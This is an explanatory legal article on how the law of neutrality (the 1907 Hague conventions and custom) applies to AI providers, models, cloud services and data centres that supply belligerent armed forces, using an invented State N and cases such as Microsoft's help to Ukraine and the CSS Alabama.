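# Neutrality obligations of AI providers in armed conflicts and civil wars

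## What neutrality means in law, and which AI services raise the question

The law of neutrality is the part of international law that governs dealings between states at war and states that stay out of the war. It applies to wars between states, and it binds states without placing any direct duty on companies. Private companies build, host and maintain much of the artificial intelligence that armed forces use. An AI provider is a company or institution that develops, hosts, sells or maintains AI models or the computing they run on. It can therefore supply an army during a war without itself breaking the law of neutrality, but its home state (where it is registered or headquartered) and its host state (where its data centres are located) may have duties concerning that supply.

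Scholars disagree about how far states' duties extend to the conduct of companies. Tang (2026), in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective*, describes the law as "only binding to states" but argues that it can in some cases cover private actors' sharing of cyber-defence intelligence. Schmid (2024), in *Optional but not qualified*, also confines the law to states but considers the 1907 drafters' distinction between public and private actors outdated. On both views, companies have no neutrality duty of their own, but it remains unsettled how much a neutral state may let its companies do.

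### Three senses of the word

In law, neutrality is the status of a state that takes no part in an armed conflict between other states, the belligerents. This status gives the neutral state duties as well as rights, above all the right to have its territory left inviolate. Drawing on Paul Seger, Schmid contrasts the ordinary meaning of neutrality, "not taking sides, being impartial or even indifferent", with the legal obligations, which are few and centre on military assistance. A neutral state need not be indifferent, and may condemn one of the belligerents or impose economic sanctions, which lawyers have come to regard as outside neutrality law.

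Neutral states often do more than the law requires. *Neutrality* (2026), published by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), distinguishes the law of neutrality from the policy of neutrality, meaning the measures a neutral state takes on its own initiative to make its position predictable and credible. In September 2026, about 70 percent of Swiss voters rejected an initiative that would, among other things, have barred the country from imposing sanctions on a belligerent unless the United Nations had adopted them first. The vote was about how strict Swiss practice should be, and neither result would have changed Switzerland's duties under international law.

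The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses neutrality as a working method. According to the ICRC's *Neutrality in war*, civilians who have lost their homes or their access to health care need help regardless of which side is right. ICRC staff have to cross front lines to reach them, and an aid organisation that favoured one army could expect the other to turn it back. The law of neutrality does not regulate this kind of neutrality.

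A company that declines to take sides in a war may refuse every army as a customer, serve both sides on equal terms, or pull out of one war and stay in another. Neutrality law does not define this position or give any status to a company that adopts it, and the company's directors can reverse it at any time. Limiting what customers may do with a model is different from declining to take sides. Bechrakis (2026), in *Code of War*, describes a dispute in which the US company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, beyond certain "red lines". A company that imposes such limits can still supply one country's armed forces and no other's, and a company that does so is hardly neutral even in the everyday sense.

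### The 1907 conventions, custom and the three duties

On 18 October 1907, a conference at The Hague concluded *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), which covers war on land (Hague V), and *Convention (XIII) concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers*, which covers war at sea (Hague XIII). Nasu (2020) traces the ideas behind them to the maritime commerce of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Neutral states wanted to keep trading, belligerents wanted to defend themselves against the damage such trade could do, and the principles of abstention and impartiality balanced these interests. In Nasu's account, the law has not developed since then, while armed forces have come to depend on networks and satellites that also serve civilians.

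Both conventions apply only between states that have joined them, and only if every belligerent has joined, which limits their use today. Where they don't apply, states are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as binding. Schmid calls custom the main source of neutrality law and notes that it has developed considerably since 1907. For instance, states no longer have to declare war before the rules apply. Custom also makes the rules for land and sea more alike. Only the naval convention bans supplying war material to a belligerent, but Schmid and Tang both apply the ban to armed conflicts between states generally.

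Lawyers usually divide a neutral state's obligations into three duties. The duty of abstention forbids it to give military assistance to a belligerent. The duty of prevention requires it to stop belligerents from using its territory for certain military purposes. The duty of impartiality requires it to apply its wartime restrictions equally to all belligerents. Commercial satellites are perhaps the closest earlier parallel to AI services. Under the duty of impartiality, according to the ICRC's *The complex neutrality of commercial space actors in armed conflict* (2023), a neutral state that restricts exports or space services to one belligerent must also restrict them for the other.

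Scholars disagree about whether all states outside a war owe these duties. Tang holds that they all do, at least as a starting point. Schmid finds plausible reasons to think that most states are now allowed to take a middle position, arming one side without joining the war, though permanently neutral states such as Switzerland and Austria are not.

Convention (V) does mention private parties. A neutral state that restricts the use of telegraph cables or wireless equipment must ensure that the companies owning them treat both belligerents alike, so the duty reaches companies through their government. The convention also treats nationals of a neutral state as neutrals. Those who commit hostile acts against a belligerent or enlist in its enemy's forces lose the protection of that status, but this does not in itself mean they have broken a rule. A person does not normally lose neutral status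 just by furnishing supplies. These provisions also refer to enlisting and living in a territory, which fits individuals better than corporations.

None of this was written with software in mind, which raises the question of whether it covers AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), a Lieber Institute post by the legal scholar Antonio Coco, states broadly agree that existing international law governs military AI, because that law applies whatever tools a state uses. The post covers the UN Charter, human rights law and international humanitarian law (the rules that protect people and limit the methods of fighting in armed conflict), but not the 1907 conventions. The same reasoning seems to apply to those conventions, so a rule about "war material" can cover AI in principle, but whether a given model is war material remains an open question.

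### Wars between states and civil wars

Everything described so far applies only in an international armed conflict, which is an armed conflict between two or more states. The threshold is low. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) adopts the test laid down by the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, under which such a conflict exists whenever there is a resort to armed force between states. It does not matter how long the fighting lasts, how many people die, who started it or why, or whether a government insists that it is not at war. The law is not settled on whether a cyber operation that disables digital infrastructure without physical damage is enough.

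The ICRC framed this test for humanitarian law, but Schmid and Tang both tie the law of neutrality to the same kind of conflict. Only acts attributable to a state can start such a conflict, so a provider that helps one side without acting for any government cannot by that alone bring its home state into a war.

A non-international armed conflict is one between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. A civil war is a large-scale conflict of this kind. The threshold is higher for these conflicts. The Yugoslavia tribunal's definition, which *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* describes as the one lawyers cite most often, requires "protracted armed violence", and the ICRC examines how organised the armed group is and how intense the fighting is. A riot or a few scattered attacks would not qualify.

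The distinction matters for AI providers because the law of neutrality does not ordinarily apply to civil wars. The FDFA states this without qualification and adds that most conflicts are now internal. Tang takes the same view but acknowledges that some scholars dispute it. In most wars where an army or an armed group might want AI, then, any limits on outside help have to come from other rules. A provider also cannot look up a war's official classification, because international law has no central authority that classifies conflicts. The parties judge for themselves, and the ICRC makes its own determination, which it generally publishes.

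### What AI providers sell to armed forces

The trade is large enough to show up in arms statistics. Two US companies, Palantir Technologies and Anduril Industries, entered the list of the world's hundred largest arms makers for 2025, and their sales grew faster than any others on it as they expanded their work in military AI. The list comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and its total sales reached a record $766 billion, according to Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026). PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* lists AMD, Cisco, IBM and Nvidia among the suppliers of the chips and networks that modern armed forces rely on.

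These forces buy some of the same AI services as other customers. They pay for access to a general-purpose model that runs on the provider's servers. An intelligence officer can use it to summarise intercepted messages, much as a law firm uses it to summarise contracts. The provider performs a new service each time the model answers, and can stop by closing the account.

Unlike office tools, decision-support systems are built for military work, so their provider can hardly claim not to know their purpose. They combine surveillance images, intercepts and other data, and propose conclusions to a commander, in some cases including what to attack.

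Cloud computing, the rental of storage and processing power in the provider's data centres, underlies both, and it is where civilian and military use are hardest to separate. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cloud company may hold an army's data and a bank's on the same physical machines, separated by access controls and virtual partitions. Companies could in principle tag or reroute the military work, but full separation may not currently be feasible for many of them.

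In SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (October 2026), Laura Bruun and Marta Bo write that many AI products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinements from their suppliers during use. They add that some armed forces rely on suppliers' advice because they lack the technical knowledge to run what they have bought. Bruun and Bo acknowledge that companies have maintained weapons and trained soldiers for centuries. Their account is also partly a forecast, because the publicly reported cases, from Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela, are still few. But if they are right, the model of an arms sale that ends at delivery fits this business badly. An engineer who adjusts a targeting system every week during a war is providing something closer to a continuing service, and a lawyer has to ask which of the engineer's acts count as supply.

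Open-weight models pose nearly the reverse problem. The developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download and run them. The developer may have no customer or contract, and has no account to close. In a separate study of export controls, SIPRI observes that many AI models are multi-purpose and open source, yet increasingly in demand for military systems.

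### An invented example

A single invented case makes the rules easier to compare. State N is at peace. A private AI provider has its headquarters there and offers three products:

- (a) a general model, which customers use by subscription;
- (b) a targeting-support system, which the provider's engineers keep updated;
- (c) an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

States A and B are at war, and A attacked first. Separately, the government of State C is fighting rebels on its own territory. N has sent no forces to either conflict. The example leaves open who the provider's customers are and where its servers are located, because several of the rules depend on those facts.

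The war between A and B is an international armed conflict, even though A started it. N is therefore a neutral state with duties towards both, unless Schmid is right and N chooses the middle position. The provider has no duty under the law of neutrality, even if A's army aims its artillery with product (b). In C, assuming that the rebels are organised and the fighting is intense enough, there is a non-international armed conflict, and on the usual view N has no duties of neutrality there. But if a neighbouring state sent its army to fight C's, the two states would be in an international armed conflict from the first exchange of fire, and N would have to review what it was supplying to each of them.

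## What a neutral state may not supply and what its companies may sell

The 1907 treaties forbid a neutral state to supply war material to an army at war, but they do not require it to stop private companies from selling the same goods. A delivery therefore breaks the supply rule only if the neutral state provides it, directly or indirectly, and it consists of war material. A company's sale of rifles does not break the rule because the state is not the supplier, and neither does a government shipment of bandages, because bandages are not war material. It can be hard to tell whether an AI service meets either condition.

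### What the articles forbid and allow

Article 6 of *Convention (XIII) concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* forbids a neutral power to supply a belligerent, "in any manner, directly or indirectly", with warships, ammunition or "war material of any kind whatever". Article 7 does not require a neutral power to prevent the export or transit, for either side, of arms or "anything which could be of use to an army or fleet". Article 7 of *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907) is almost identical, and lawyers call the two common Article 7.

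Tang points out that "anything useful to an army", which companies may sell, is a wider class than the "war material" that a neutral state may not supply. Grain and accounting software, for example, are useful to an army, but few people would call either war material. On the text alone, a neutral state may supply such goods itself, while its companies may sell weapons as well.

A neutral state may still restrict private sales, but Article 9(1) of Hague V requires it to apply any restriction impartially to both belligerents, so it cannot ban sales to only one of them. *Neutrality and Inter-State Intelligence Sharing During International Armed Conflict* (Coventry, 2024) cites the jurist Yoram Dinstein, who describes it as equally lawful for the state to ban all private sales of war material to the belligerents or to let both buy on the open market.

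A neutral state can apply the same rules to both sides and still trade more with one of them. Robert Kolb and Richard Hyde, whom Tang quotes, say that neutrals usually continue trading as they did before the war. If N's provider had a large contract with A and none with B when the war began, N could normally let that continue. On their account, N would depart from neutrality if it changed the terms to B's disadvantage or, in some extreme cases, if it continued a very unequal trade and gave B no chance to take part.

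Article 9(1) also covers only measures the state takes. If the provider itself chooses to sell to A's army but not to B's, N has restricted nothing. If a ministry in N told the provider to refuse B, the refusal would look much more like N's own restriction. The exception is that N must make sure private owners of communications equipment also treat both sides impartially.

Article 6 has no counterpart in the convention on land war, but Tang gives two reasons for applying it there too. First, Article 1 of the naval convention protects neutral territory as well as neutral waters. Second, according to commentators whom Tang cites, the conference's preparatory papers envisaged applying the rules to kinds of warfare that nobody had planned for in 1907. Coventry reaches the same result from the duty of impartiality, the context of the two conventions and state practice. The land convention also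 offers some support, because it expressly excuses a neutral state from stopping private arms exports to an army, which would have had little point if the state were free to send the arms itself.

### When a private sale becomes state supply

Article 6 covers weapons supplied "directly or indirectly", so a government cannot evade it by passing them through a company. The dispute is over how much less government involvement is enough to turn a private sale into state supply.

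Tang argues that Article 7 gives neutral states fairly little protection. In the dictionary Tang uses, to supply something is to make it available, and "indirectly" includes acting through another person or an "instrumentality". A state can make software available to an army by arranging the sale, authorising it or, in Tang's view, tacitly approving it. Tang also argues from the rule's purpose, because governments now channel a good deal of military help through companies, and a rule that covered only whoever made the delivery would miss it. On this reading, Article 7 protects a neutral state only until it facilitates, endorses or takes part in the trade.

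Coventry, whose master's thesis had the support of the British Army's legal service, finds much more room for private trade. The Canadian and US military manuals both preserve the old distinction between states and private sellers. Many states control arms exports, but this would change customary law only if they believed the law of neutrality obliged them to do so, and the Harvard Manual on air and missile warfare found no sign that they do. On intelligence, Coventry cites Lassa Oppenheim, who wrote in 1912 that a neutral state need not stop its subjects from giving information to belligerents by letter, telegram or telephone. Dinstein took much the same view in 1984.

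Some lawyers cited by Coventry, including Michael Bothe, think modern export controls have changed the rule. They argue that a state with the legal power to stop an arms export to a belligerent must use it, and that a state that approves the export is in breach. In the 1971 Namibia case, Judge Fouad Ammoun of the International Court of Justice likewise required neutral governments to show due diligence in preventing individual acts contrary to neutrality. Coventry acknowledges that there is no firm authority either way. Official manuals are better evidence of what states accept than one judge's opinion, though Canada and the United States have arms industries and an interest in keeping the trade free.

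Where the two readings differ depends on what the state has done. State ownership is probably the least contested case. If N's government owns the provider and directs the sale, the company is an instrumentality in the plain sense of the word, and the sale is hard to call private trade. A minority shareholding that gives N no say in the sale would be a much weaker basis for treating N as the supplier.

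Tang's evidence on financing comes from the European Union. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU paid for lethal aid to Ukraine through a fund called the European Peace Facility. Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained from the vote, citing neutrality. They seem to have thought that paying for weapons raises the same kind of problem as sending them. But all three have long-standing policies of neutrality, and such states may abstain out of caution as well as legal duty. Still, it would be strange if N could pay for A's targeting system and then defend itself by saying that a private company supplied it.

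Promotion is harder to classify. Tang lists endorsement among the acts that end Article 7's protection, but also accepts that a government may voice political support for a private company's work if it adds nothing more tangible. On that basis, a minister in N who praises the provider's work for A has done nothing unlawful. An embassy that sets up the demonstration and helps negotiate the contract has given tangible help, which probably ends the protection on the broad reading.

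The disagreement has its largest practical consequences for licensing. A government that requires permission for arms exports approves every lawful sale, so if approval amounts to supply, Article 7 protects hardly any of that country's arms trade. Bothe's side accepts this. Tang is more hesitant. Export licensing, in Tang's view, does not necessarily show partiality, but a government that knowingly allows the sale of military items to a belligerent may create "the perception (or reality) of partiality". A perception of partiality is not a breach, and Tang does not say exactly when it becomes one. Holding states responsible for the sales they approve would also have an awkward result for AI, because a state that left AI services unlicensed would have approved nothing and would therefore be safer under neutrality law than a state that examined each sale.

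State involvement is weakest when a state knows about a sale and does nothing. Tang suggests that once a customer goes to war, even "the failure to halt existing contracts" could count as a breach by the neutral state. This is the least convincing part of the broad reading. Failing to halt a private contract is inaction, and Article 7 expressly provides that a neutral power need not prevent such exports. Tang reads the article the same way elsewhere.

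The narrower reading also has limits. During the American Civil War, private buyers acquired warships in Britain for the Confederacy and had them partly fitted out there. In 1872, an arbitration tribunal found that Britain had breached its neutral duties by failing to prevent this. Article 8 of Hague XIII now obliges a neutral government to use the means at its disposal to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out or arming a vessel if the government has reason to believe the vessel will be used against a state with which it is at peace. A shipyard may therefore export naval guns in crates, but the government must try to stop it from mounting them on a cruiser for the same customer. The article covers vessels, and applying it to a software system would require a very broad interpretation.

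Coventry identifies a second limit that fits AI better. A neutral state may not let its territory become a belligerent's base of operations, and enough private activity can make it one. Coventry thinks regular support for targeting may be enough, as may the work of a large private company that offers military intelligence services. Because this limit comes from the duty of prevention, N could respect the supply rule and still have to act against a provider whose staff in N were helping A choose targets every day.

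### Whether code, data or a model can be war material

The treaties do not define war material, and in 1907 a definition was hardly necessary. Tang proposes judging an item by its effect on the course of the war rather than by its type. The effect must be military and tangible, but the item need not be lethal, and the army may use it for attack or defence. Malware and spyware can be war material under this test, as can the AI tools Tang mentions, which guide drones, organise supply chains or analyse battlefield data in real time.

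Other scholars support parts of this. Luca Ferro and Nele Verlinden, quoted by Tang, argue that neutrality forbids help with "a direct and effective impact" on a belligerent's ability to wage war. They count body armour and military intelligence as such help, but not humanitarian aid, which remains lawful. Their examples are all recognisably military, so they support Tang on lethality without clearly extending the ban to civilian products that an army finds useful. Noam Neuman suggests that intelligence about a belligerent's cyber operations could, by analogy, count as war material. Irish practice points towards a narrower view, because Ireland sent Ukraine non-lethal supplies instead of weapons and regarded this as consistent with its policy of military neutrality.

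Cordey and Kohler (2021), in *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace*, conclude that a neutral state may not provide cyber weaponry, but they list its definition, dual-use exports and military intelligence as open questions. In a passage quoted by Tang, they argue more firmly that a state violates neutrality if it shares military intelligence about one belligerent with another. They reason from the 1923 draft rules on air warfare, which required a neutral state to prevent aerial reconnaissance on a belligerent's behalf. When they wrote, only six states had addressed neutrality in their official statements on cyber law, and nobody had publicly documented any state practice. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, has since recorded a 2024 statement by Austria. Because governments have said so little, almost everyone in this debate argues by analogy.

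As Tang reports, Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt argue that malware is best compared to a communication and is neither a weapon nor war material, though it may have great military value. Fidler, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes their position as a challenge to the prevailing one in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 guide by a group of experts on how international law applies to cyber operations. Biller and Schmitt reason that an attacker may not control the route by which packets of code reach the target, and that a neutral state will rarely be able to identify those packets as they pass through its networks. Tang replies that a grenade launcher's effect also depends on the terrain and the user's skill, and that a duty does not disappear because it is difficult to enforce.

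Both replies seem right, but the two sides are partly discussing different rules. Biller and Schmitt asked whether a belligerent may send malware through a neutral country's networks. Their two reasons concern transit and do not apply when a neutral government gives finished code to an army, because the government then knows what it is sending and to whom. Their argument therefore only weakly supports the idea that a state may supply whatever software it likes.

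Coventry makes the more direct case against treating data as war material. Intelligence can be sent over a network, stored as a file on a device, or recorded in a physical form such as a map, and Coventry would count only the physical form because calling data "materiel" stretches the word's natural meaning. (Schmitt supervised the thesis, so the two views are not fully independent.) The argument relies on the Tallinn Manual, where most of the experts held that data is not an "object" in humanitarian law. Yet most of them also thought that a belligerent may not send a cyber weapon across neutral territory, even as data over public networks, so they evidently did not think that being intangible exempts software from the rules on munitions. Coventry's distinction would also, oddly, make a map war material when it is printed but not when it is emailed.

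A state that shares intelligence with a belligerent breaches neutrality whether or not the intelligence counts as war material. Coventry regards such sharing as a breach of strict neutrality called "unneutral service", an older label for help such as carrying a belligerent's dispatches. The US Navy's handbook, which Tang quotes, similarly treats passing information about military operations as inconsistent with abstention and impartiality. A model is different because it is a tool and carries no report about the enemy. If it is not war material, it is less clear which other rule would stop a neutral government from handing it over.

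Tang's test usefully covers the software that modern armies depend on. Its main weakness is that N has to decide whether a delivery is lawful before it can see the effect. Tang does count potential as well as actual impact, which works well for a targeting system but would also cover many ordinary products if an army used them on a large enough scale. Switzerland's War Material Act, which Tang cites in support, looks at design rather than impact. It covers equipment "specifically conceived or modified" for combat that is not generally used for civilian purposes. N could apply that test in advance, and it would cover a targeting system but not a general-purpose model.

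### Contraband lists and the Swiss colonels

Tang supports the effect test with evidence from both world wars. In 1939 France, newly at war with Germany, published a list of absolute contraband, meaning goods its navy would seize at sea if they were bound for the enemy. Besides weapons, the list included means of communication, maps, pictures, papers and machinery "necessary or appropriate for the conduct of enemy operations". Britain adopted a similar list. Tang infers that states have long treated non-lethal goods as war material.

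Contraband lists show that armies at war valued information and equipment as well as guns, but they are weaker evidence of what a neutral state may not supply. A belligerent draws up a contraband list to warn traders what it will seize, and it has good reason to make the list long. Private trade in the listed goods remains lawful under neutrality law, though the trader risks losing the cargo. Contraband law also has a conditional category, which has traditionally included food and fuel bound for the enemy's forces. If everything on a contraband list were war material under Article 6, a neutral government could hardly sell grain to a belligerent.

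Coventry also uses contraband as a guide but reaches the opposite conclusion. The London Declaration of 1909 left intelligence off its contraband lists and treated it separately as unneutral service. Britain's exceptionally long lists of late 1915 included maps and plans of belligerent territory at a scale of four miles to the inch or larger, but no other intelligence. Coventry finds little sign of intelligence on more recent lists. The French list of 1939 also fits Coventry's distinction, though it looks like a counterexample, because everything on it that carried information was a physical object. Maps and pictures mostly travelled on paper at the time, so we cannot really tell from a list of that period whether France was concerned about the paper or about what was on it.

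The Swiss colonels' affair of 1915–16 bears more directly on intelligence. Two German-speaking Swiss colonels regularly passed daily intelligence briefings to the Central Powers, Germany and its allies. According to Tang, a Swiss military court found that this breached neutrality because the briefings gave those powers "a certain, even if only formal and external, advantage". The case is good evidence that a neutral state's officers may not pass intelligence to one side. Because the colonels were serving officers, the court did not have to decide whether a private sale had become state supply.

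The case is less helpful on the meaning of war material, because the court could find a breach of neutrality without deciding whether a briefing was war material. The court's reasoning also fits awkwardly with Tang's own test, which requires a tangible effect on the fighting, whereas the court required only a formal advantage. Tang also draws on a 2005 German judgment on American and British military use of German territory and airspace during the Iraq War, in which the court looked at the practical effect of Germany's help. But the German case concerned the use of neutral territory, so it does not settle the meaning of war material either.

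### Microsoft's warnings to Ukraine

The best-documented test of these arguments involves cybersecurity. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had been giving Ukrainian officials threat intelligence and advice on defending against cyberattacks. The targets included Ukrainian military institutions and manufacturers. Microsoft had warned the government about wiper malware, which destroys data on the machines it infects. It continued to track hackers linked to Russian military intelligence, and in June 2023 it described another wave of their attacks.

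The US government's part is less clear. In September 2023 John Plumb, an assistant secretary of defense, called Microsoft's sharing of threat information "remarkable" and credited it with a direct impact on the course of the war. Tang also cites a March 2022 press report that a US federal programme for industry cooperation on cyber defence was focusing on Ukraine. In April 2022 the Justice Department announced that, with a court's authorisation, it had disrupted a network of infected devices controlled by Russian military intelligence. Tang credits Microsoft with helping to take down Russian-backed networks of this kind. Such an operation may raise other legal questions, but the supply rule fits it poorly because it delivers nothing to Ukraine.

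Tang concludes that the United States likely violated neutrality law by endorsing Microsoft's help. On the first condition, Tang argues that the United States did not need to send the warnings itself, because it endorsed and facilitated the transfer. On the second, the warnings were much more than raw data, because Microsoft's analysts had found patterns in the attacks and interpreted them. This analysis let Ukraine judge how close a threat was and protect its networks. Tang gives no weight to the defensive purpose, because a fact that seems harmless can become useful for an attack once somebody combines it with others. For example, Ukraine combined American information about the location of Russian mobile headquarters with its own intelligence to direct artillery strikes.

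This finding is open to several objections, the first of which concerns the role of the state. Microsoft is a private company, and on the narrower reading the United States had no duty to stop it from giving Ukraine information. Plumb's remarks, made more than a year after the first warnings, show approval, but by Tang's own account political support for a private company's actions is not enough. The finding therefore depends on whether officials facilitated these particular warnings, and there is little public evidence that they did. A programme of cooperation with industry makes it plausible but does not establish it.

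The second condition is also open to doubt. Coventry would not treat a warning sent over a network as war material. Tang relies on the view of most of the Tallinn Manual's experts that each component of a cyber weapon counts as the whole weapon, but a warning about malware is not a component of malware. The headquarters example is not a close match either. In that case the United States government itself supplied information about where to aim, whereas Microsoft's warnings identified which of Ukraine's computers were in danger.

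Tang has the stronger position on the effect test. A US defence official publicly credited the warnings with changing the course of the war, and Russia could cite that statement against the United States. Under the US Navy's handbook, the case for a breach would be stronger still if officials had passed on the warnings themselves, since a cyberattack by Russian military intelligence on a country that Russia is invading is very likely a "military operation". The case is therefore reasonably strong on what Ukraine received but much weaker on who supplied it. But Tang adds that defensive cyber intelligence is not always unlawful, and that the United States could probably justify any breach here as a response to Russia's aggression.

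### The three products of State N

The targeting-support system, product (b), comes closest to falling under the ban. If N's defence ministry buys it and gives it to A, N is the supplier. Its engineers built it for combat, so it is war material under both the Swiss definition and Tang's test. The objection that it is only software has little force for a system that proposes targets. If N itself passes on those proposals, it is also sharing intelligence, which strict neutrality forbids whether or not the system is war material.

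If the provider sells (b) to A privately and N does nothing, common Article 7 protects N on the narrower reading and on most versions of the broad one. N would still have to consider whether the engineers' regular work on targeting had turned its territory into a base of operations. If N licensed the sale, the narrower reading would permit the licence as long as N would grant B one on the same terms. Bothe and others who favour the broad reading would call the licence a breach, and Tang might too. The engineers' updates make N's position worse, because Tang would have N review a peacetime arrangement once the customer is fighting, and under (b) N would always have another delivery to review.

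For the general model, product (a), the first condition usually settles the matter, because A's army subscribes as any business might and N has no part in it. The case is harder if N pays for A's subscriptions as aid. Under the Swiss definition, (a) is not war material, because the provider designed it for everyone. Under Tang's test, the answer depends on whether A's officials use it to draft tax letters or to sort intercepted messages, and N may be unable to find out. N could limit the aid to civilian ministries or forbid military use. Tang counts restrictions on military use among the ordinary regulatory measures that do not in themselves suggest partiality. Tang thinks cloud services need more care, because sellers often bundle storage with computing resources that can help with surveillance and targeting.

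Product (c), the open-weight model, fits the rule least well, because Article 6 concerns supply to a belligerent power and the provider offers the file to the whole world, not to a particular recipient. Even if N had paid for the training, it would have given both sides the same thing on the same terms. The results might still be unequal, for instance if A had enough computing power to run the model and B did not. That could be a problem under Tang's view that neutrality requires impartiality in effect as well as in intent. Kolb and Hyde's account of trade suggests that it is not, since they accept unequal results where the terms are equal.

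N could lose that protection through its later acts. If it ordered the provider to block downloads from B but not from A, it would breach Article 9(1) by restricting only one belligerent. If N's defence ministry retrained (c) on pictures of B's vehicles and sent the new version to A, N would be supplying one belligerent with a tool modified for combat, and the public release of the original would be no defence.

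## Data centres and networks on neutral territory

A neutral state's duty of prevention applies even if a private company owns the equipment on its territory and the government has sold nothing. The state may, however, leave its public communications networks open to both sides. Neither rule clearly covers data centres. A data centre is closest to what the treaties prohibit if it serves a single army, and closest to what they permit if it provides a public service that soldiers happen to use.

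### Convoys, stations and cables

Article 2 of *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* forbids belligerents from moving troops, or convoys of munitions or supplies, across neutral land. It concerns the armies' own convoys, so it does not contradict the exemption for private arms exports. A belligerent army would break the rule by driving a lorry full of servers across neutral land to the front, just as it would with a lorry full of shells.

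Article 3 forbids a belligerent to erect "a wireless telegraphy station or other apparatus" on neutral territory to communicate with its forces on land or sea. A belligerent also may not use a station it set up there before the war, if the use is purely military and the station has never been open for public messages. Cordey and Kohler point out that "other apparatus" is broad enough to cover computer networks without an analogy to radio. They also note a possible loophole, which nobody seems to have examined, for equipment that communicates only with forces in the air or in space, such as, perhaps, a drone control station.

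Under Article 5, a neutral state "must not allow" the prohibited acts on its territory. Cordey and Kohler call this duty absolute on land, whereas the naval convention requires only that a state use the means at its disposal. But they also describe the duty as one of best efforts, and report that most scholars make it depend on whether the state can detect and counter the activity. Some softening seems unavoidable, because a state can hardly "allow" something it has no way of knowing about.

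Under Article 8, however, a neutral state need not forbid or restrict belligerents' use of telegraph cables, telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a company owns them. At the 1907 conference a delegate, Colonel Borel, explained that the article dealt with equipment whose operation, "for the transmission of news, has the character of a public service". This reasoning applies well to the internet but less well to a rented cluster of processors, which does much more than transmit data.

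Article 9(1) requires any restrictions to be impartial, as with exports. Article 9(2) adds that the state must ensure that companies and individuals who own cables or wireless equipment observe the same obligation.

### How Article 9(2) reaches private companies

Article 9(2) is the closest the convention comes to a duty of neutrality for a private provider. Elsewhere the convention mostly allows states to leave private business alone, but this provision requires them to make companies treat both sides impartially. If a cable company favours one side, its government may have broken the treaty by allowing it.

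It is less clear what triggers this duty. On a narrow reading, it applies only once the government has imposed a restriction, which companies must then apply evenly. On a wider reading, a restriction that a company imposes by itself is enough. If N has made no rules and a private cable company carries A's messages but refuses B's, N has no duty to act on the narrow reading but must step in on the wider one. Cordey and Kohler describe the article as a duty to ensure impartial access to privately owned infrastructure, which fits the wider reading. The text supports either reading, since "the same obligation" could mean applying the state's restrictions impartially or applying any restriction impartially.

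Van De Velde (2022), in *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Armed Conflict*, takes the duty much further. The chapter likens data transfers to telecommunications, likens data-processing tools to munitions, and places social networks between the two. It concludes that neutral states must monitor what their companies give to belligerents and make sure the help is even-handed. The state would act as an "umpire", judging whether a requested service favours one side, and could stop the export or delay it until the war ends. Van De Velde concedes that the volume of data may make this impractical, but adds that few international armed conflicts are under way at any time.

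Van De Velde reads Article 9(2) too broadly. The article names the owners of communications equipment, but Van De Velde also applies it to exports of data-processing tools, which look more like the goods whose private export a neutral state need not prevent. The chapter is also inconsistent about companies. It states that neutrality law "imposes obligations on corporations directly", and soon afterwards that technology companies are not directly subject to it. Only the second statement matches the treaty.

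Cordey and Kohler argue more narrowly, and more convincingly, that any analogy that brings a technology under Article 8 must also bring it under Article 9. If N justifies its inaction by comparing its provider's model to a telegraph, it accepts that it must also ensure that the provider is impartial. On the wider reading, the provider could no longer close the accounts of B's army while serving A's, and N would be in breach if it allowed this.

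N could avoid this by denying that the model resembles a telegraph. It would then lose the protection of Article 8, but it would not automatically have to shut the service down. The Swiss delegation noted in 1907 that Articles 6 to 9 were clarifications and not a complete list, so nobody should infer that anything they omit is forbidden.

### The *Alabama* and the wireless stations

The CSS *Alabama*, a Confederate warship built in Britain, strongly influenced modern discussion of what a neutral state must do about private activity on its territory. The ship left the Laird shipyard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, unarmed in July 1862. The American minister in London had already given the British government evidence that the Confederacy had ordered it, but officials were slow to act, and it sailed before they could detain it. Off the Azores, it took on guns that other ships had brought from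 Britain. It then captured or destroyed more than sixty Union merchant ships.

Britain had recognised the Confederacy as a belligerent and declared itself neutral, and the United States later demanded compensation. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871 the two governments agreed on the rules that arbitrators would apply. A neutral state had to use "due diligence" to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out a ship that it had reasonable grounds to believe would make war on a friendly power. It also had to stop such a ship from leaving, and could not let a belligerent use its ports as a base of naval operations. Britain denied that these rules had been law in 1862 but agreed to be judged by them. In September 1872 the tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold.

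The tribunal held that a neutral state must take care in proportion to the danger that its failure would create for a belligerent. It also refused to accept gaps in British law as an excuse. By that reasoning, N could not defend itself by saying that its parliament had never given it power over cloud companies. The 1907 conference then replaced "due diligence" in the naval convention with "the means at its disposal". That wording is more lenient towards states with few resources, and Cordey and Kohler take it to mean that a neutral state need not acquire the latest technology to enforce its neutrality. But a state that never passed the necessary law has a weaker excuse than one that lacks detection equipment through no fault of its own.

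The American experience in the First World War is closer to computing, because it concerned fixed equipment that handled information. Britain cut Germany's only transatlantic telegraph cable at the start of the war, which left Germany dependent on wireless and on other countries' lines. President Wilson's government banned anyone on American territory from sending "unneutral" or coded messages by wireless. Cordey and Kohler recount that the US Navy then took over two German-owned stations and two Marconi company stations, after it had caught stations reporting ship movements to belligerent warships or strongly suspected them of doing so.

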